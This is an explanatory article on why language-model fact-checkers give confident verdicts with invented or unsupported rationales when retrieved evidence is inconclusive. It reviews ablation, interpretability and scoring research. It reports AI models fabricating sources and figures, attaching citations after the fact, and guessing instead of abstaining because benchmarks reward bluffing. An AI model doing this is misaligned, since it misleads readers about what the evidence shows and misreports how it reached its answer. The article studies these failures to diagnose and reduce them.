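# Why language-model fact-checkers give confident but unsupported verdicts when the evidence is inconclusive

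## How a language-model fact-checker works and what an unsupported rationale is

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a claim is true and to give reasons for the judgement. A professional may spend hours or days checking one claim by hand, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own, can now do much of this work. They write search queries, read the passages that come back, and produce a verdict and a rationale. The verdict is a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and the rationale is the written reasons for it.

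When a search does not settle whether a claim is true, a human fact-checker can report that the evidence is insufficient. Many language models give a firm verdict anyway, and some support it with facts or sources that the search never returned. Researchers explain this in different ways. The model may be answering from what it retains of its training text, its developers may have trained and instructed it to reach a verdict, or the search and the checks on it may be at fault. Some also dispute that relying on memory is a flaw in a fact-checker.

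### From claim to rationale

Two kinds of information can shape a verdict. Retrieved evidence consists of the passages or search results that a system places in the model's input for a particular claim. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the model can state from its training alone, with no document in front of it. (The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

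In *SANCTUARY*, Dharamvaram and Hakak (2025) describe a system in which a small language model first reads a claim, with its date, speaker and place, and labels it supported, refuted or conflicting from memory, before any search. They withheld the option "not enough evidence" because a model that abstained would leave the later stages short of evidence. The same model then writes five to ten questions about the claim and answers them itself. Its prompt, or written instructions, allows it to fabricate facts and figures if needed. The system uses these question-and-answer pairs as search queries, on the theory that a made-up passage on the right subject will match more real passages than the claim alone would.

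The system searches a store of web pages collected for the claim, first by keyword and then by meaning, and keeps at most eight passages for each question. A second, larger model receives the claim, the questions and the passages, writes out its reasoning in steps, and ends with one of four labels, which now include "Not enough evidence".

The label from the opening step is a prior verdict, the one a model gives before it sees any evidence. Other systems don't necessarily ask for one, but researchers can get it from any model by leaving the evidence out of the input. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) put each claim to a model several times without evidence. They count the model as confident on a claim if every answer is the same, and as uncertain if the answers vary. Combining confidence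 with correctness gives four states: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain but right, and uncertain and wrong. Final accuracy doesn't show these differences. A confidently wrong model may keep its answer even when given a sound passage, while an uncertain model has no stable answer to return to.

Memory can enter at other steps too. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes errors typical of each stage. A model that rewrites a messy social-media post as a clean claim, or splits a long claim into parts, can overgeneralise or add content of its own. A model that gathers evidence can generate supporting text that no source contains. A model that explains the verdict can write plausible reasons that do not reflect the evidence.

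A fact-checker can mix the passages in its input with the model's own memory, and this mixing is hardest to see in the verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that we cannot tell from a correct label which of the two produced it.

### Verdict labels and inconclusive evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is one of two collections of labelled claims that recur throughout the research. Annotators wrote its 185,445 short claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering many of them to change the meaning. Annotators then checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. The test set has equal numbers of all three labels.

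*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators gathered evidence from the web as questions and answers, using a search tool restricted to pages older than the claim. A different annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then had to reach the same verdict from those questions and answers alone. Because journalists tend to pick doubtful claims, only 6.2% of the test set is labelled "not enough evidence" and 62.0% is labelled "refuted", which is the score a program would get by answering "refuted" every time.

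Both collections avoid the words "true" and "false". Thorne and colleagues avoided them because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. Guo and colleagues add that fact-checking systems often do not assess the evidence itself, so a verdict reflects only how well the claim fits whatever the search returned. Strictly, "supported" describes a relation between a claim and some documents, but readers are likely to take it as a statement about the world. Much of the disagreement over memory is about which of these a fact-checker should provide.

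Evidence is inconclusive when it is missing, too thin to settle the claim, or contradictory. Schlichtkrull and colleagues illustrate missing evidence with the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator finds no earlier curfew, but there might have been one that was never recorded online. Their example of thin evidence is for a claim that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic. Indian law permits such a shutdown, which is relevant but does not show that anyone announced one. Contradictions can be small. Thorne and colleagues found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd.

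When evidence is missing or thin, a fact-checker should usually abstain, meaning it should decline to give a decisive verdict. Its coverage is the share of claims on which it does give one. FEVER has no separate label for contradictory evidence. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for it, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system that uses this label doesn't give a decisive verdict, but it does assert that the sources disagree or that the claim misleads. The label can therefore apply even when the evidence is clear, as with the claim "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

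The lack of any supporting source causes the most trouble, because it sometimes counts against a claim and sometimes means nothing. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough evidence" wherever they would still feel doubt, even if the original fact-checkers had marked the claim false for want of support. Finding no support counts against a claim only if the places searched would have contained evidence had the claim been true. For a rumour that India's central bank had banned a banknote, the annotator first established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website and then looked there, so finding nothing was evidence against the rumour. In the internet-shutdown case, the government's usual channels did not publish in English, so an English-language search could have missed a real announcement.

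The two datasets differ even on how to label the same sentence, "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues advised "not enough information", because a page that describes the singer as Colombian does not rule out a second citizenship and annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allowed "refuted", because she is so well documented that a Canadian connection would have been recorded. Dharamvaram and Hakak go further in the prompt for their system's final step, where they define "refuted" to include cases in which "there is no evidence to support the claim". A model following that wording may answer "refuted" where AVeriTeC's annotators would have abstained, even though the system was built for the AVeriTeC benchmark.

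### Truth, support and cause

Three questions about a verdict are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the retrieved evidence supports it, and whether that evidence caused the fact-checker to give it.

Whether a verdict is true depends on the facts, though in practice researchers compare it with an annotator's label. Anyone can judge whether the passages support a claim by reading them together, without knowing how the model works. Whether the evidence caused the verdict depends on what happened inside the model, and to find out, someone has to change the evidence and run the model again.

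A grounded verdict depends on the retrieved evidence and would change if that evidence were removed. Deng and colleagues test for this with a procedure called evidence ablation. The system takes a claim and a set of sentences, then returns a label and the sentences it cites. The experimenters delete the cited sentences, run the system again on the rest, and repeat this for several rounds. In their example, if only one sentence supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, deleting it should change the verdict from "supported" to "not enough information", however well known the band is. One weakness of the test, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge in their own training data, is that annotators rarely mark every relevant sentence. If another supporting sentence remains after the deletion, the model is right to keep its verdict.

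Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, alter evidence instead of deleting it. For example, they replace a date with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model reports the false date, it was using the passages, and if it repeats the original, it was using memory. They also borrow a distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage entails the statement attached to it, and faithful if the passage also influenced that statement. A correct but unfaithful citation is post-rationalised, meaning that the model already had its answer and attached a passage that agrees with it. Checking whether the passage supports the statement cannot reveal this, because the passage does support it.

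A verdict can therefore be true but ungrounded, as when a model recalls the right answer and ignores the page. A grounded verdict can be false if the page is out of date. If the model misreads a passage, its verdict can depend on that passage even though the passage does not support it. Agreement with the prior verdict does not prove that the model relied on memory, since the evidence might have been enough on its own.

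An unsupported rationale states or cites things that the retrieved evidence does not contain, whether or not the verdict is right, so the rationale has to be judged separately. Common sense has to be exempt, or nearly every explanation would fail. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators reason that if 33% of a group had been vaccinated by 31 January, a figure of 50% by 1 February is unlikely. They limited common-sense facts to basic ones that an average English speaker would know, such as "Canada is a country" but not "Canada is the third-largest country". When the evidence was insufficient, annotators had to write down what was missing.

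They also report a real case of a true verdict with invented support. The claim was that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of the recommended daily intake of vitamin K and 112% of vitamin A. ChatGPT, working without a search tool, labelled the claim supported and attributed matching vitamin K figures to the US Department of Agriculture, which had made no such statement. It also invented a vitamin A figure of 338%, which does not match the claim.

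A rationale with no invented content can still misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning).

### An invented example

In an invented example, a model checks the claim that the small town of Elderwick moved its 2023 harvest fair indoors because of rain. The claim is true, but nobody wrote about the move online and nothing about it was in the model's training text. The search returns one page about the town, with its population, its river and a line on its old market hall, but nothing on the fair. A second run without the page leaves each of the verdicts below unchanged.

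| Output | Is the verdict true? | Does the evidence support it? | Did the evidence cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not enough information. The page describes the town but does not mention the fair." | It takes no side on the fair | Yes, abstention fits the evidence | Removing the page cannot show this |
| "Supported. The *Elderwick Gazette* reported that heavy rain drove the fair into the market hall." | Yes, by luck | No | No |
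| "Refuted. Weather records show a dry weekend, and the fair took place on the green." | No | No | No |
| "Refuted. No source reports that the fair moved indoors." | No | No | The page did not; the lack of a report may have |

The fact-checker still abstains when the page is removed, as it should, because abstaining is also the right answer when a search finds nothing. Evidence ablation is a test for decisive verdicts. To test an abstention, an experimenter would add a genuine report on the fair and see whether the label changed to "supported".

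The lucky guess is the hardest of the four answers to catch. Its rationale takes the market hall from the page, so a reader who spots the match may trust the rest, even though the evidence didn't decide the verdict. If an annotator had learned of the move from a paper archive and entered "supported" in the answer key, scoring by label accuracy would give full marks to the answer with the invented *Gazette* report and none to the abstention. The dry-weekend answer's rationale is also unsupported, and the evidence didn't decide its verdict either, but the answer key would expose the error.

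"No source reports that the fair moved indoors" accurately describes the search results, but the verdict "refuted" doesn't follow from it. A small-town fair can change venue without leaving any trace online, just as an old Kenyan curfew might have left none, so the verdict under AVeriTeC's rule would be "not enough evidence". The same lack of reports would be a good reason to answer "refuted" if Elderwick's council posted every change of venue on its website and the search had covered that site.

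## The view that the model answers from memory when evidence runs out

According to the first explanation for unsupported verdicts, a model answers from what it learned in training whenever the retrieved evidence fails to settle a claim. It gives the verdict it would have given without a search, and its rationale presents that verdict as a finding from the evidence. The explanation could apply to FEVER's claims, which come from Wikipedia and whose subjects probably appeared many times in the training text, but not to the Elderwick fair, because nothing about it was in that text.

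The case for this explanation rests on experiments that remove evidence. If an experimenter removes a passage and the model's verdict stays the same, the passage was not necessary for that verdict, and memory is the obvious alternative source. Deng and colleagues make this argument by testing off-the-shelf models on four datasets and taking two measurements of what happens inside a model.

### Deleting the cited evidence

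Their test, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, is the repeated evidence ablation described earlier. They delete the sentences the model cites and ask it about the same claim again. They stopped after four deletions because accuracy had levelled off and because models that went further often cited sentence numbers that did not exist.

The test uses only claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The correct verdict is therefore "supported" or "refuted" at first, and it becomes "not enough information" once the sentences supporting that verdict are removed.

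In the Queen example, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, labelled the claim as supported and cited the right sentence. After that sentence was removed, the model could keep its verdict by citing sentence 7, which did not support the claim, citing a sentence that was not on the list, or citing nothing.

Three scores summarise how a model behaves over many such claims. All of them use accuracy, the share of claims that receive the annotators' label. If a₀ is the accuracy with every sentence present, and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each deletion, the scores are:

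- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀, the proportion of the original accuracy that the model loses after one deletion.
- End-State Retention = 1 − a₄/a₀, the proportion it has lost after four.
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4, which uses the average accuracy over all four rounds and ignores a₀.

A grounded model loses its accuracy at once because it stops giving decisive verdicts, so all three scores are high when a model behaves well. The name "End-State Retention" is confusing, since a score of 100% means the model has retained nothing.

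Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same model, matches the annotators' labels on 83.08% of FEVER claims when it has all the sentences. It loses 43.79% of that accuracy after one deletion (its Immediate Sensitivity) and 67.85% after four (its End-State Retention), so its accuracy falls to 46.7% and then to 26.7%. Its Ideal Offset of 62.83% means that accuracy averaged 37.2% over the four rounds.

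The table gives the FEVER scores that Deng and colleagues report for four off-the-shelf models. The accuracies after deletion come from the same calculation.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | After one deletion | After four deletions | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.91% | 78.21% | 71.27% |
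| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (Google) | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.15% | 98.33% | 90.72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (Alibaba) | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 66.95% | 95.45% | 84.98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.79% | 67.85% | 62.83% |

GPT-4o-mini would rank first on an ordinary accuracy test, but it still gives almost a fifth of the claims their original label after four deletions. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is the least accurate at the start and the most sensitive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and dependence on evidence.

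Part of the trade-off may arise because some models abstain more readily in general. "Not enough information" is never the right answer at the start of the test, so a cautious model loses accuracy in the first round and gains credit in every later one. A model that abstained on every claim would get a perfect Ideal Offset without reading anything.

### Signs of memory inside the model

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it was using memory. They compared a fact-check in which the model received the claim, its evidence sentences and an instruction to verify the claim strictly against that evidence with one in which it received only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge.

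A neuron in a language model is a small computing unit, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to an input. For each version of the task, Deng and colleagues ranked the neurons by activation and kept the strongest ones, which together made up 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, which they take as a sign of shared fact-checking behaviour. They attribute the neurons that appeared only in the memory-only version to knowledge from training, which may compete with the evidence.

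These figures do not show that recall produced the persistent verdicts. Both versions of the task use the same claim and ask for the same kind of judgement, so many neurons would respond in both even if the model recalled nothing. A comparison with an unrelated task would show whether 73.3% is high. The neurons that differ might be responding to the change of instruction or to the absence of a document. To show that certain neurons supply remembered facts, an experimenter would have to switch them off and see whether the persistent verdicts disappeared.

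The other measurement uses the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the input at one stage of the computation. Deng and colleagues recorded it at the last layer, immediately before the model began its answer. They treated each hidden state as a point in space and drew two arrows from the full-evidence point, one to the state after some deletions and the other to the memory-only state. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A cosine of 1 would mean that the deletions moved the hidden state directly towards the memory-only state, and a cosine of 0 would mean that they moved it at a right angle to that direction.

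As the deletions continued, the cosine rose for FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence) and Check-COVID (claims about the pandemic). The increase was sometimes small, as on SciFact, where the cosine rose from 0.427 to 0.456, narrowing the angle from about 65 degrees to 63. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model reverts to memory as evidence disappears.

Each deletion also makes the input more like the memory-only input, which contains no sentences. That alone would cause some drift. But a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to abstain drifted less over its own deletions on those three datasets, so the shrinking input is probably not the whole explanation. On Climate-FEVER, which pairs climate claims with isolated Wikipedia sentences, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped.

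But the trained version is also about to give a different answer, and a hidden state recorded just before an answer may mostly reflect that answer's first words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found this in Qwen3-1.7B, which often began its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The ten words that the probe associated most strongly with refusal were all forms of "as". Drift towards the memory-only state could likewise mean that the model is about to give a decisive label, whether or not that label comes from memory.

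Kazei also compared each probe with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. The hidden state added at most three percentage points when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which was within the noise. It added 7.4 points when distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. Without this comparison, a researcher can mistake information about the question for information about what the model knows.

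### How recall and copying compete

Studies that change a model's internal activity give firmer evidence that memory and retrieved text can compete. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between tokens, so they can carry a name from a retrieved passage into the answer. Feed-forward networks process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. Both add their results to a running total that the model uses to predict the next token, so the passage and memory can both influence the same word.

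The more firmly a model has memorized a fact, the less likely it is to follow a passage that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests of five models on passages that contradicted what they had learned. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity cut the odds of following the passage by 31–40%. Llama followed the passage 84.6% of the time for its least firmly memorized facts and 53.8% for its most firmly memorized ones. The paper also cites earlier findings that when passages contradict one another, models tend to follow the one that matches their memory. A fact-checker with this tendency could give a decisive verdict on contradictory evidence.

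In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) showed that they could switch models between the two sources. They used three models of one or two billion parameters and wrote two kinds of sentence containing a false answer. One kind stated the falsehood directly, for example that Elkhorn Ridge lies in the Americas, when it is in Antarctica. The other mentioned the false answer in passing, for example by saying that heirloom seeds come from the Americas. They averaged each model's internal states for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state on new questions.

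When a sentence stated a falsehood with authority, the models almost never gave the true answer. Adding the direction made Google's Gemma 2 2B recall the true answer instead for up to 66% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When the sentence was vague, the models tended to recall the true answer without intervention, and subtracting the direction made them copy the false answer more often. Causing copying took an intervention a tenth as strong as causing recall did, worked at several points in the text and did little harm to fluency. Causing recall worked only when the researchers intervened at the false answer itself, and it made the output less fluent.

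A passage that seems to answer the question can easily override what these models remember, but they still answer from memory when the passage only mentions a relevant name. The latter case resembles a fact-check with thin evidence, and it is the best experimental support for the idea that models answer from memory when evidence runs out. However, the set-up favoured that result. Farahani and colleagues chose questions that the models could answer from memory. In the prompt, they told the models to use internal knowledge if the context was absent or unclear, and forbade them to say that they didn't know.

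A model's memory can interfere even when the evidence is good. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied answers from Llama-2-7B that human annotators had checked against accurate, relevant passages. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, truthful answers matched the parts of the passage that the head had picked out more closely than answers with unsupported content did. In the answers with unsupported content, the feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the model's next-word predictions more.

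They then disturbed the attention of heads that specialise in copying, and amplified the feed-forward networks most closely linked to errors. Both changes affected the probability the model assigned to truthful answers more than similar changes to other heads and networks did. These components therefore probably help keep an answer faithful to a passage, although the result does not show that they caused each error. In most cases the attention heads had found the right information, but the model lost it while writing the answer. A fact-checker could therefore read the decisive sentence and still produce a rationale that departs from it.

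A later study complicates the link between feed-forward activity and error. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and used a larger model to judge whether each citation supported its statement. The feed-forward networks contributed more strongly when the models wrote correct citations than when they wrote false ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that a model's memory can confirm what a passage says, and that false citations arise when reading and recall are poorly coordinated.

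The two results are compatible, since one concerns unsupported text and the other concerns false citations. They also rely on different measures, and Dassen and colleagues consider the one in *ReDeEP* unreliable. Their own signals are far from decisive, since the best detector they built from them scored 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, if strong feed-forward activity also accompanies correct citations, it isn't enough on its own to show that a model has ignored the evidence.

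### When a familiar name prevents abstention

Competition between recall and copying affects what a model answers, but a separate process may affect whether it answers at all. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

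Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name, so it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, which appear to switch on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport.

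The same mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, even though it could not recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

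In fact-checking, this would mean that a model is less likely to abstain when the subject is famous, even if it knows nothing about the particular claim. It could give a confident verdict with invented reasons on an obscure claim about Queen, but abstain on the same claim about an unknown band. The verdict would depend on recognising a name, which is a weaker kind of memory than recalling a fact.

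That is an extrapolation, because none of these questions came with retrieved evidence or asked for a verdict. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change features much more than the model normally does, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. They infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

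Other models may have the opposite default. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found internal features that marked refusal but none that marked a wrong answer, which suggests that the model attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. References to events after its training ended seemed to be the trigger. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about such events. It never refused questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

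Kazei also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal on 30 questions that it had refused. At the strongest setting, 77% of the refusals became wrong answers. Once the model stopped refusing, it mostly made up answers rather than giving facts it remembered. A model can therefore give an unsupported answer even when it has no relevant memory.

### Whether a persistent verdict must come from memory

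In Fact-Ablated Evaluation, a verdict can also persist because some of the evidence remains. Llama-3.1-8B cited 69.4% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as evidence, so about three in ten remained after the first deletion. Supporting sentences that the annotators never marked may also have remained, so some of the persistent verdicts may have been justified.

Leftover evidence does not easily explain the differences between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite cited 66.7% of the marked evidence, slightly less than Llama, and so left slightly more behind. But its accuracy fell to 20.1% after one deletion, while Llama's fell only to 46.7%.

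The differences between datasets are harder to interpret. After four deletions, Llama's accuracy was 26.7% on FEVER and 18.8% on Climate-FEVER, but only about 6% on SciFact and Check-COVID. FEVER and Climate-FEVER take their evidence from Wikipedia, which models know well, so the gap fits the memory explanation. But Wikipedia may also repeat a fact in several places, so some evidence may survive the deletions, while four deletions may leave very little of a short research abstract.

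The test also assumes that a model used the sentences it cites. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give reason to doubt this for Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other to find out what made it add a citation. Matching names had a large effect, as when "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

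The model's internal state at the answer was not one of the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. It should have been if the model cited whatever it had just used. Van Dort and Heuss also restored over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the components that promote citation, with almost no effect on the answers. They did not trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering may overlap more than these results suggest. Still, a model might cite one sentence because it contains the name "Queen" and take its verdict from another. Deleting the cited sentence would leave the one it used in place, and the test would count a grounded verdict as ungrounded.

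Because the scoring depends on accuracy, it can mislead in two ways. If a model changes from "supported" to "refuted" when its evidence is removed, its accuracy falls and it is scored as sensitive to evidence, although it should have abstained. Deng and colleagues checked for such reversals and found few. The highest average rate was 2.98%, for Llama on SciFact, and Llama's rate on FEVER was 1%. The scoring also misses reliance on false memories. A model that wrongly labels a claim "refuted" and repeats that label through all four deletions never adds to its accuracy, so the scores could understate how often models rely on memory.

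A more direct test would compare each persistent verdict with the verdict the model gives on the same claim without evidence. Asking for the latter several times, as Sun, Shang and colleagues did, would show which claims the model answers consistently. If the model is answering from memory, verdicts should persist mainly on those claims and match the consistent answers. Verdicts that persist on the other claims would suggest guessing.

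It is also unclear how far the results apply to newer systems. The models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025 and are all small or inexpensive versions. Most of the work on internal mechanisms used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Deng and colleagues argue that larger models do not become more grounded simply because of their size, but their own results for two Qwen-2.5 models suggest otherwise. The 32-billion-parameter model had higher Immediate Sensitivity than the 7-billion-parameter one on all four datasets. On FEVER, the smaller model still labelled 13.5% of claims correctly after four deletions, compared with 3.8% for the larger. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that persistence grows as models learn more.

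The low final accuracies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B are the most serious problem for an explanation based on memory alone. Both models presumably remember that Queen is a British band at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B does, yet they almost never gave the original verdicts once the evidence was removed. Memory may well supply the answer when a model gives a decisive verdict without evidence, but something else must also affect whether it gives a verdict or abstains. Training is probably one such factor, since ordinary fine-tuning on claims with complete evidence makes Llama far more likely to keep its verdicts after the evidence is removed.

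## The view that models are trained and told to give a verdict

A second explanation for unsupported verdicts is that models guess because they have been rewarded for it. Developers choose the tests, training examples and instructions, all of which can favour giving a firm answer over abstaining.

### How scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam, who may guess or bluff when they don't know an answer because a blank earns nothing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

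Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this tends to produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. They imagine a list of statements, half valid and half plausible errors, and sort it by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when writing is then at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model sorts them badly unless it has seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

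Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance during post-training, when they adjust it to be more useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from one to ten, but its marking guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with invented facts.

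Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, k = 0 and the threshold is 0. Any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. If k = 3, the threshold is 3/4. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, the expected score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so it should answer.

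Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, a model can't adjust its caution to the test, and a model that suits a lenient test will do badly on a strict one.

Wrong answers need a heavier penalty in fact-checking than in questions about birthdays, because verdicts are easier to guess. A penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough to make guessing a birthday at random lose points on average. But a random choice between "supported" and "refuted" is right half the time if the two are equally common, so the penalty has to exceed one point. In AVeriTeC, where 62% of the test claims are labeled "refuted", the penalty would have to exceed 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6 points, to stop a program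 from gaining points by always answering "refuted".

Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model has a search tool, a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to settle the question. If the test scores only the label, it also doesn't penalize a false rationale, so a model would lose no points for inventing the *Gazette* report about the Elderwick fair.

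The calculation describes what a model would do if it maximised its test score. It doesn't show that developers trained their models for these tests, or how much of the guessing in current models comes from such training. Experiments that change the training are better evidence of its effect.

### When "not enough information" is the right answer

The comparison with exams only partly fits fact-checking, because "not enough information" can be the correct label. On a test that includes such claims, a model earns a full point for abstaining on them. If the test scores plain accuracy, the model should choose the most probable label, which means abstaining when "not enough information" is more probable than either "supported" or "refuted".

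When a search returns nothing useful, the answer most likely to be scored correct depends partly on the mix of labels. In FEVER's test set, the three labels are equally common, so abstaining is the best bet as long as searches fail more often for "not enough information" claims than for claims with either of the other labels. In AVeriTeC, "refuted" claims outnumber "not enough evidence" claims by ten to one. Searches would have to fail more than ten times as often for "not enough evidence" claims before abstaining became a better bet than answering "refuted". A developer who tunes a system for label accuracy on AVeriTeC therefore has little reason to make it abstain.

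Some tests give systems no reason to abstain. Deng and colleagues left "not enough information" claims out of their data because these claims come without documents, and the quality of a separate search would have affected the results. Abstaining therefore never improves a system's accuracy score before any deletion. They also note that some evaluations of generated text combine "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single "non-support" category. On such a test, a system gains nothing by distinguishing contradicted claims from unresolved ones.

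### Training on claims that always come with evidence

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER claims. They gave the model each claim with a set of sentences and trained it to produce the annotators' label and cite the sentences that justified it. Every claim was either supported or refuted, and the sentences always included the evidence.

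The model's accuracy on FEVER rose from 83.08% to 96.18%. Its Immediate Sensitivity, the proportion of that accuracy it lost when the experimenters deleted the sentences it had cited, fell from 43.79% to 10.75%. The same happened on three datasets the model had not trained on.

| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Immediate Sensitivity before | Immediate Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
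| FEVER | 83.08% | 96.18% | 43.79% | 10.75% |
| SciFact | 82.66% | 90.04% | 47.72% | 9.77% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.35% | 84.45% | 37.14% | 3.92% |
| Check-COVID | 83.05% | 87.91% | 44.72% | 9.24% |

On FEVER, these figures mean that the fine-tuned model still gave the original label for 85.8% of claims after one deletion and 85.6% after four. The original model matched only 83.1% of the labels when given every sentence.

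Deng and colleagues attribute this to training that never penalised a model for keeping its verdict when evidence sentences were missing and that verdict had become wrong. Every example had complete evidence and raised the probability of the correct label. A model could reach that label by reading the evidence, remembering the fact or picking up clues in the claim's wording, and the training rewarded all three equally.

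The training examples also had only two possible verdicts, and "not enough information" was never the correct answer. Raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of the others, so every example made the model a little less likely to abstain.

The loss of abstention can't explain the whole result, though. A model that could no longer abstain and had nothing else to go on would have to guess between "supported" and "refuted", and it would be wrong much more often than this one was. This model must have had some other clue to the right label, possibly from memory or from patterns in how annotators worded false claims.

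Leftover evidence is a less likely cause on FEVER. The fine-tuned model cited 85.1% of the sentences that annotators had marked, up from 69.4% before fine-tuning, so the first deletion removed more of the evidence. On SciFact, the share fell from 67.5% to 42.8%, so some of the persistent verdicts there may have rested on sentences the model hadn't cited. But Deng and colleagues trained another version with fuller lists of evidence and still no missing-evidence examples. It cited 75.3% of SciFact's marked sentences, yet its Immediate Sensitivity was only 14.35%.

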